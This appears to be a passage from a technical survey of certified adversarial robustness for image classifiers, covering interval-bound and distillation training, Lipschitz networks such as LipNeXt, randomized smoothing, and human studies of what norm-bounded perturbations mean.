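Gaussian loss smoothing leaves the relaxation unchanged and averages the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smooths out the jumps and makes tight relaxations usable for training. The paradox is therefore a problem of optimisation, and tight bounds are still better for verifying a trained network.

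### Combining intervals with attacks

Pure interval training heavily penalises networks for loose bounds that a better verifier could later tighten. Newer methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, uses an attack to find a damaging input, then applies interval propagation to a small box containing that input, inside the original ball. In the example, an attack could find (1, 0). For the box with x₁ between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval bound on the margin is 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.55.

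MTL-IBP, which *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 1.09. A related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins before computing the loss. The margins 0.5 and −1.5 average to −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.97. In both methods, α = 0 is pure adversarial training, α = 1 is pure interval training, and developers can choose any value in between.

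These combined losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A sound verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, provides the certificates by checking the trained network.

In 2023, MTL-IBP networks achieved about 80% clean accuracy and about 63% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, and about 53% and 35%, respectively, at 8/255.

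Two methods from 2026 improve on this by distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". The teacher has the same design as the student but is trained only against attacks, so it is more accurate and harder to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to reproduce the values entering the teacher's last layer. It reports significantly better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods achieved for ReLU networks, and its students have far higher certified robustness than their teachers.

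*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) proposes AD-CERT, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher's class probabilities instead of its internal values. The student receives an attacked image and must match the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered one, while a separate interval loss keeps the student certifiable. Melis and colleagues prove that this matching has the same effect on the weights as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. In a comparison under equal conditions, imitating probabilities gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than imitating internal values. They report the highest certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

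Such comparisons depend heavily on how carefully the developers tuned each method. *CTBENCH* (2024) reran the main algorithms with equal training schedules, the same certification method and systematic tuning. Almost all the algorithms exceeded their published results, and the claimed advantage of the newer ones shrank considerably. The certified networks also made many of the same mistakes, which suggests that some images are hard for all these methods.

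The best method also depends on whether clean or certified accuracy matters more. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) tuned each method for both and kept only the networks that no other network beat on both. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, all of these networks were trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. At 8/255, plain interval training was best for higher clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP were best for certified accuracy.

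### A certificate from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

Certification after interval-based training can still require a long search. A network with a known Lipschitz constant needs no search. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. For Euclidean distances, moving the input by ε changes the list of scores by at most Lε. The margin shrinks fastest when the predicted class loses Lε/√2 and a rival gains the same amount, which reduces it by √2Lε in total. The prediction therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

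m / (√2L),

where m is the margin at the original input. Running the network once gives m, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation. Brau and colleagues give the general version for L^p norms, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound. For Euclidean distances, the constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

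In the example network, the first layer has a spectral norm of √2. The margin is 2.5 minus the sum of the two hidden values, and that sum can change by at most √2 times the Euclidean change in the hidden values. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √2 × √2 = 2, and the certified radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25, exactly the largest safe radius. (The general formula gives only 0.88, because it allows for a change in class A's score, which is constant in this network.)

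For the L∞ norm, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is 2 for each layer, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is only 0.625. The true L∞ constant of the margin is 2. The product is twice as large because it allows for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both changing by 2 at once, which no single step can do. A step of (1, 1) changes only the first, and a step of (1, −1) changes only the second. Interval propagation allows for the same impossible combination, and its largest provable radius was also 0.625.

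This conflict does not arise in the Euclidean case, because the first layer stretches every step by a factor of √2. That includes the step (1, 0), which has the greatest effect on the last layer because it raises both sums equally.

Even in the L2 norm, the certificate is exact only at some inputs, because a single constant must bound the slope everywhere, including where the function is steepest. At (−1, 0), the example network also has a margin of 2.5, so the certified radius is again 1.25. But the nearest input with zero margin is 2.25 away, because the margin is constant over the first part of the path to it.

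Some designs avoid multiplying the Lipschitz constants of individual layers. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) derive conditions on the weights that bound the Lipschitz constant of a block of several layers as a whole. On 121 tabular datasets, their networks were 3 to 13% more accurate than networks built from an earlier type of Lipschitz layer.

Other designs suit the L∞ norm. Each unit in SortNet (2022) adds a constant to each input, sorts the absolute values of the results and takes a weighted sum of them. The absolute values of the weights total at most 1, so a unit's output can't change by more than the largest change to any of its inputs. SortNet certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 55%. Both figures are higher than the 2023 results of MTL-IBP.

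### Layers that preserve length

Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm would make the network's Lipschitz constant at most 1, but it would also shrink the margins. A matrix with a spectral norm of 1 may shorten most vectors, so after many layers little of the difference between two images may remain. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

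Ordinary gradient steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to deal with this:

- Developers can add a penalty to the loss that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality. This keeps the matrix only approximately orthogonal, so the constant of 1 is not guaranteed.
- They can compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix and θᵀ is its transpose. For 2-by-2 matrices, it always gives a rotation.
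- They can start with an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each training step, instead of adding a correction.

The ReLU activation function never increases distances, but it discards differences between negative values by setting them all to zero. Networks that combine length-preserving layers with ReLU cannot even represent the absolute value function without reducing its slope. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use MinMax, which sorts pairs of values and keeps both. GroupSort does the same for larger groups.

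Training must also produce large margins. Common loss functions subtract an offset from the correct class's score during training, so the network has to give that class a larger lead. Multiplying all scores by ten does not help, because it multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten too.

The constant still affects training, because cross-entropy rewards large score differences. If the constant is low, the network can achieve these only by placing its boundaries far from the images. A high constant lets it fit images close to a boundary, which favours clean accuracy. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the constant after each pass through the training data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. This gives developers a principled default, but they still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness.

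### LipNeXt

Until recently, the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal limited most Lipschitz networks to a few tens of millions of parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) presented a design trained with up to 2 billion parameters.

LipNeXt updates its matrices by small rotations. Computing a rotation from a gradient requires a matrix exponential, which is slow, but the updates in large networks are so small that the first few terms of its power series are accurate enough. The approximation errors accumulate, so the training program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

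Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the grid wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values) preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the grid and may reverse the sign of every value. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

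The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks, AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025), on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show certified accuracy at different L2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
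| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model allowed the larger networks to improve at every radius.

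On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, the network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate network of the same size, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0% and 22.4%. With 1 billion parameters, the results were 55.9% and 40.3% at radius 36/255, and 40.2% and 21.1% at radius 1. LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters, had reached 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. The gain at 36/255 is much smaller because BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated training images, had already reached 40.7%.

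These percentages are not comparable with the L∞ results. A change with a Euclidean length of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by only about 0.65/255. But the L2 ball also allows larger changes to a few values, so neither kind of result implies the other.

A Lipschitz certificate also depends on calculating the constant correctly. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method, power iteration, approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. They cite a 2025 study by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the code of an earlier Lipschitz certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, so its matrices may not be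 exactly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1% too much, the overall constant would be about 1.03 instead of 1, and a sound certificate would have to allow for this.

### Does certification have to lower accuracy?

At an L∞ radius of 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks classifies about 74% of test images correctly under attack, but no verifier has certified a comparable share. The ReLU networks trained for certification in 2023 classified about 53% correctly even without an attack.

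Part of this gap could come from the relaxations themselves. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval propagation cannot prove. Baader and colleagues (2024) found in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the tightest relaxation of individual ReLUs cannot give exact bounds for some simple functions of several inputs, no matter how the network computes them.

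The larger of two numbers is such a function. A network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, but the triangle relaxation allows 1.5 at (1, 1).

These theorems do not show that certified networks must be inaccurate. A certificate requires the bound on the margin to be positive, but not exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had proved in 2020 that a ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired while keeping its interval bounds equally close. But that network may be enormous, and training may never produce it.

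Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification are compatible in principle if images of different classes are far enough apart. If any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier can set each class's score to minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class. At an image of class c, the score for c is 0 and every other score is at most −2r, so the margin is at least 2r. Moving the input by ε changes each score by at most ε, which reduces the margin by at most 2ε. The classifier is therefore correct on every image and certifiably robust at every radius below r.

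The assumption is plausible for standard datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were about 0.21 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual radius of 8/255. However, the classifier in the argument requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and a developer has only a sample. The argument shows that a trade-off is not inevitable on separated data, but it does not show how to learn such a classifier from limited data.

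The effect of more training data supports this explanation. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If that rate continued, each further gain of the same size would require doubling the training set again.

### How much depends on the random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random initial weights and the random order of the training images. Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks differed only in their seeds, and their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But the share of images that α,β-CROWN could certify at an L∞ radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

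Le and Cao repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify as showing frost or not. The standard deviation was smaller but still reached 11.8 points. That is more than the largest improvement in any of the 11 papers on certified robustness they surveyed, which was 9.85 points. None of the papers reported confidence intervals. The survey included LipNeXt, with its gain of 8 points on ImageNet.

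This comparison probably overstates the problem for certified training. All of Le and Cao's networks were trained in the ordinary way, without optimising margins over a ball, and networks trained on a bound may vary much less. The largest MNIST spread also occurred at a radius where about half the images were certifiable, so small differences between networks could change many results at once.

Each certificate remains valid despite the spread, because it applies to one network with fixed weights. A developer could therefore train several networks and keep the one with the most certificates. To test whether that network's advantage would carry over to new images, Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. On MNIST, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 at every radius. On the Mars photographs it was as low as 0.311, so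 the best network on one half was often not the best on the other.

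## Randomized smoothing: certificates that hold with high probability

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, whereas Lipschitz networks get their certificates by restricting every layer. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The label that is most likely under the noise provably stays the same when the image is perturbed within a certain L2 radius. The program can only estimate the label probabilities from a sample, so its certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

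### Two different classifiers

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They call the original network the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g assigns to an image x the label that f is most likely to return when Gaussian noise is added to x. The noise is independent for each input value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

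The certificate applies to g, not f, and the two can disagree. At (1.2, 0), the example network from the earlier sections outputs A with a margin of 0.1. With σ = 1, it assigns B to about 52% of the noisy copies of that point, so g outputs B. f may also have adversarial examples inside a ball certified for g. A system that relies on the certificate must therefore act on the result of the vote.

Smoothing also needs a base classifier that is accurate on noisy images. Ordinary training data does not include them, so Cohen and colleagues added noise with the same σ as the smoothing noise to the training images.

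### Where the radius comes from

Suppose f labels noisy copies of x as class A with probability p_A, and there is only one other class, B. When an attacker shifts x by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too. If p_A is all we know about f, we have to assume that the inputs f labels B are placed so that this shift raises the probability of B as much as possible.

Moving the cloud multiplies the probability density at a point z by

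exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²),

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ. This factor depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. In the worst case, B therefore occupies everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, which is a half-space.

The problem now has only one dimension. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, because A would otherwise not have probability p_A. Class A keeps more than half of the votes until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the runner-up has its own probability p_B, and A's lead disappears when the two shifted probabilities meet. This gives the general formula

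R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these two probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities whose smoothed label the perturbation changes. Earlier guarantees for the same procedure gave smaller radii.

For the example network at (0, 0) with σ = 0.5, the probability of A is about 99.36%, which gives a radius of 1.245. If the network output B exactly where x₁ exceeds 1.25, the probability would be 99.38% and the radius exactly 1.25. The actual radius is slightly smaller because the network also outputs B at some points further left, such as (0, 3), and the formula counts their probability as if it lay just beyond the flat boundary. With σ = 1, the probability of A falls to 86.7% and the radius to 1.11, so more noise doesn't always give a larger radius.

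### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies and picks the most common label as its candidate.
2. It classifies a fresh set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many receive that label. The set has to be fresh because a label that happens to win a sample tends to be overrepresented in it.
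3. From the count, it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A, and it uses 1 minus this bound in place of p_B. If the bound exceeds ½, the program returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

With the usual setting of α = 0.001, the program has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust. This chance comes from the program's random draws, so the limit applies to each image.

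The number of samples limits the certified radius even when every noisy copy receives the same label, because n agreeing samples give a lower bound on p_A of only α^(1/n). The table gives this radius in multiples of σ for α = 0.001.

| Samples | 99% receive the same label | All receive the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 2.21 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 2.29 | 3.81 |
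| Unlimited | 2.33 | No limit |

On the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used, 100,000 samples took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

A program that needs only the label, not the radius, can use far fewer samples. With 100 samples, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close to decide at the required confidence. The share fell to 4% with 1,000 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by moving an input toward the edge of its certified ball, where the winning label may have barely more than half of the votes. g still gives the right label there, but a program with a limited sample will often abstain.

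### What the radius means for each pixel

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the probability of the top class, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. This noise is very strong for pixel values that run from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, its typical Euclidean length is about 28, or 24 times the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an L2 radius of 1 covers a change of 255 steps to one value, 80 steps to ten values or 8 steps to 1,000 values. If each of d values moves by ε, the change has a Euclidean length of ε√d, so the L2 certificate guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d:

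| Images | Input values | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.35/255 |
| ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.76/255 |

The CIFAR-10 figure is below the usual test radius of 8/255. The ImageNet figure is less than one step between neighbouring colour values in the usual 8-bit format, so the converted L∞ certificate covers no 8-bit image except the original.

### Can a different kind of noise help?

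Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm, and other distributions suit other norms. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise for the L1 norm. With additional training for stability under noise, they certified 39% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 4, compared with 14% in earlier work using Laplace noise. Three studies from the same year, including theirs, found that no similar improvement is available for L∞.

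*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* by Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) gives the simplest argument, using a classifier that depends only on the sum of its input values. If an attacker raises each of d values by ε, the sum rises by dε. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum and typically moves it by only σ√d. A change of about σ/√d per value therefore affects this classifier as much as the noise does, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

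Kumar and colleagues derived a limit on the L∞ radius that can be certified using any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent across the d input values. When the top two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius cannot exceed 7.07σ/√d. Gaussian noise gives 2.33σ/√d, so the best possible noise of this kind gives a radius at most about three times larger. For σ = 0.5, the limit is 16.3/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet. The radius for uniform noise shrinks faster as images grow, in proportion to 1/d.

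In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that certifying a fixed radius for every base classifier requires noise that grows with d for any p above 2. The noisy inputs must have almost the same distribution before and after any permitted perturbation, because otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. The variance of the noise on at least 99% of the input values must therefore grow at least in proportion to d^(1 − 2/p), which is d for L∞. They concluded that the noise would eventually obscure the image, and that dividing the L2 radius by √d gives almost the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can certify.

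Yang and colleagues' result is the most general because it allows the noise distribution to vary from image to image. Even then, the largest L∞ radius that smoothing can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

### What these limits assume

All three results concern the worst base classifier that fits the observed label probabilities. A trained network is unlikely to depend only on the sum of its inputs, so the smoothed classifier may be robust at much larger L∞ radii than the program can certify. The results also do not apply to verifiers that examine the weights, such as those based on bound propagation.

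A smoothing method can therefore do better if it uses more than the label probabilities. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) used the structure of a decision-tree base classifier to obtain stronger guarantees. Yang and colleagues mention a method that collects many more statistics about the base classifier's outputs but was 100 times slower. They leave open whether the interaction of more than two classes could help. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023 survey) describes two other approaches. One also samples from a second noise distribution, which adds computation. The other first reduces the image to fewer dimensions, which can save computation.

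Cohen and colleagues observe that a larger version of the same picture can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise. The larger image can therefore take four times the σ, which gives four times the L2 radius and the same L∞ radius. The noise variance and the number of pixels both grow 16-fold, as Blum and colleagues require, but the picture is still recognisable because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the information. The warning from Blum and colleagues applies more strongly when the additional pixels carry new detail that the classifier needs.

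The L2 radius may not shrink as the input dimension d grows, although some papers suggest it does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound with a factor of 5/√d and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the bound's other factor is the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a limit of roughly 5σ in any dimension. The L2 radius therefore shrinks only if σ has to fall as images get larger.

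### Removing the noise before classifying

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. The classifier needs no retraining and can be an online service whose weights are secret. However, the early denoisers were too weak, and the results for models with secret weights fell short of those of Cohen and colleagues.

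Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are much better denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used them in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. The input to a diffusion model at each step is the image multiplied by √a, plus noise of variance 1 − a, where a depends on the step. The program chooses the step at which (1 − a)/a = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √a and uses the model to estimate the clean image. For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, a is 0.8.

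The program runs the model once per noisy copy, instead of the hundreds of times used to generate an image. This is faster and gave more accurate labels. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds new noise and so can only destroy information about the original. The table shows their results on ImageNet, with clean accuracy in brackets. The middle column gives the best result among the other methods they compared.

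| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best other method | With a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 57% | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 44.6% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (57%) | 30.4% | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 23.4% | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Each entry uses whichever σ worked best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the results in a column. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but in their own figures another method is slightly ahead at 2. The large gains are at small radii, where the denoiser has less noise to remove. They also depend on a strong classifier trained on additional data, whose accuracy was 88.6% before smoothing. Even so, the 54.3% at radius 1 is more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt later certified without random sampling.

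With a classifier fine-tuned on denoised images, the method certified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 35.5% at radius 1. Methods that trained the whole classifier for noise did better at radius 1, certifying up to 39.8%.

These certificates need a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Taken literally, this latency means that each certificate takes more than four hours. If 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, each certificate takes about eight minutes.

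Work in 2025 concentrated on the denoiser's errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) showed that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the model's estimate of the noise. The classifier therefore receives slightly inaccurate images, and the discrepancy grew with σ on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. The paper's method searches for noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then trains the classifier on the result, which requires much less computation than retraining the diffusion model. The paper reports the highest certified accuracy so far for L2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

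*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that additional denoising steps made the labels more variable on ImageNet, as Carlini and colleagues had suspected. Taking a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy reduced this variation and raised certified accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy. A vote favors whichever label is already more likely. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 99% of the time, but if that chance is 40% and all wrong attempts give the same label, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

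### Smoothing at the speed of a controller

A camera-guided controller processing 20 frames per second, with 100,000 samples per frame, would need 2 million network evaluations every second. That would take about 2,400 A100 processors at the speed Carlini and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 images. Running the samples in parallel also multiplies the memory required, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*.

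With 100 samples per frame, the load falls to 2,000 evaluations per second, but the largest possible radius falls from 3.81σ to 1.50σ. The controller would also need a safe response for frames on which the program abstains.

The error probabilities also accumulate. If each certificate has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in 200 decisions, or ten seconds of driving, can be as high as 0.2 (0.18 if the errors are independent). This is much easier to fix than the computing load. Setting α to 0.000005 per decision keeps the total to at most 0.001 for those ten seconds, and with 100,000 agreeing samples, the radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.67σ. Keeping the same total for a full hour, or 72,000 frames, would reduce the radius to 3.57σ.

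The program must correct for sampling error. Massena and colleagues describe an early method that used smoothing to produce sets of labels meant to contain the true label with a chosen probability, even under attack. The method treated its sampled averages as exact, so this guarantee did not strictly hold until later work accounted for the sampling error.

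## What a small norm ball stands for

To conclude from certificates that a network will be reliable in use, a developer needs four further premises:

- Every input in the ball means the same as the input at its centre.
- The changes that inputs undergo in use stay within the ball.
- The certified test inputs represent the inputs that the network will receive.
- An output that stays the same is correct.

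If the network classifies the centre of the ball correctly and every input in the ball has the same meaning, then an output that stays the same throughout the ball is correct for all of those inputs. But a ball small enough to preserve meaning may be too small to include the input changes that occur in use.

### How people judge images inside a ball

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant chose labels for a set of small images. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw images altered to fool a network while looking the same to people. A third group saw images that were altered by a similar amount, but with the aim of misleading people as well.

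The studies covered three measures of distance, L0, L2 and L∞. For L0, which counts the changed pixels, a team member redrew parts of MNIST digits by hand. For L2 and L∞, an algorithm altered CIFAR-10 photographs. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
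| L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two images can therefore be close in all of these measures and still look like different things. But the distances for the photographs were much larger than verifiers usually certify. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual radius of 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than 40 times the radius of 36/255 common for Lipschitz networks. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at smaller distances.

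In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured when people first notice a change to an image. Participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just see it. The analysis included only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks.

One alteration to the cat image changed 288 randomly scattered red colour values, and another changed 288 red values around the eyes. Participants noticed the scattered change at a median of 62 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and the change around the eyes at 37. At the same number of steps, the two alterations have the same size in every L^p norm, because they change the same number of values by the same amount. If any of these norms matched perception, people would have noticed both at the same step. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues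 (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also report that L^p norms do not correlate with human judgement.

These results undermine the original reason for using small balls, which was to keep changes invisible. A certificate can still be useful when the changes are visible, as long as the object is still recognisable.

### When keeping the label is the mistake

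If a change inside a certified ball alters the correct label, the certificate proves that the network will get the changed input wrong. Suppose that, for the example network from the earlier sections, the correct label is B wherever x₁ exceeds 0.8. The certificate for radius 1 at (0, 0) is still valid, but it guarantees a wrong answer on the strip where x₁ is between 0.8 and 1, which is a tenth of the square.

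Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such changes on MNIST. For each digit, their program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes in size. It then moved the original's pixels towards the match as far as an L∞ radius of 0.3 allowed. Forty people labelled the test images. The most common human label changed for 21% of the altered digits, or for 14% if at least 70% of people had to agree on the new label. A second version of the attack, which altered about 25 pixels by any amount, changed the most common label for 55%.

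Networks trained for L∞ robustness kept the old label on nearly all the digits that people labelled differently after the L∞ attack. But an undefended network did too, so this result does not show that robustness training caused the errors. The second attack gave mixed results. The undefended network agreed with people on 54% of the changed digits, compared with 38% for one network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels and 58% for another robust design.

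A later study by largely the same team gives clearer evidence, because it includes a certified network. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. They altered 100 digits within that radius, first with a program and then by hand:

| Attack within radius 0.4 | Digits whose label people changed | Network agreed with people |
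|---|---|---|
| Automated | 37% | 60% |
| By hand | 88% | 12% |

In each row, the two figures add up to nearly 100%, as expected for a network that keeps the original label throughout the ball. Such a network agrees with people only when they keep that label too.

A radius of 0.4 is very large for MNIST, where nearly every pixel is either black or white. An attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4. At radius 0.5, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image with all pixels at 0.5. No classifier can then be robust at two images that it labels differently, because it would have to give the grey image both labels.

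Photographs differ because current certificates for them cover changes much smaller than those needed to replace the object shown. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry using a change of 23.2, and showed that a nearly invisible change to the same photograph could be larger, at 24.3. Any L2 radius that covers the nearly invisible change therefore also covers the strawberry, but both changes are far larger than the radii of up to 3 that randomized smoothing has certified on ImageNet.

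It is therefore plausible that, at the radii now certified for photographs, nearly every image in the ball has the same meaning. There may be exceptions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see with only a small change in norm. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs too, once networks become robust at larger radii.

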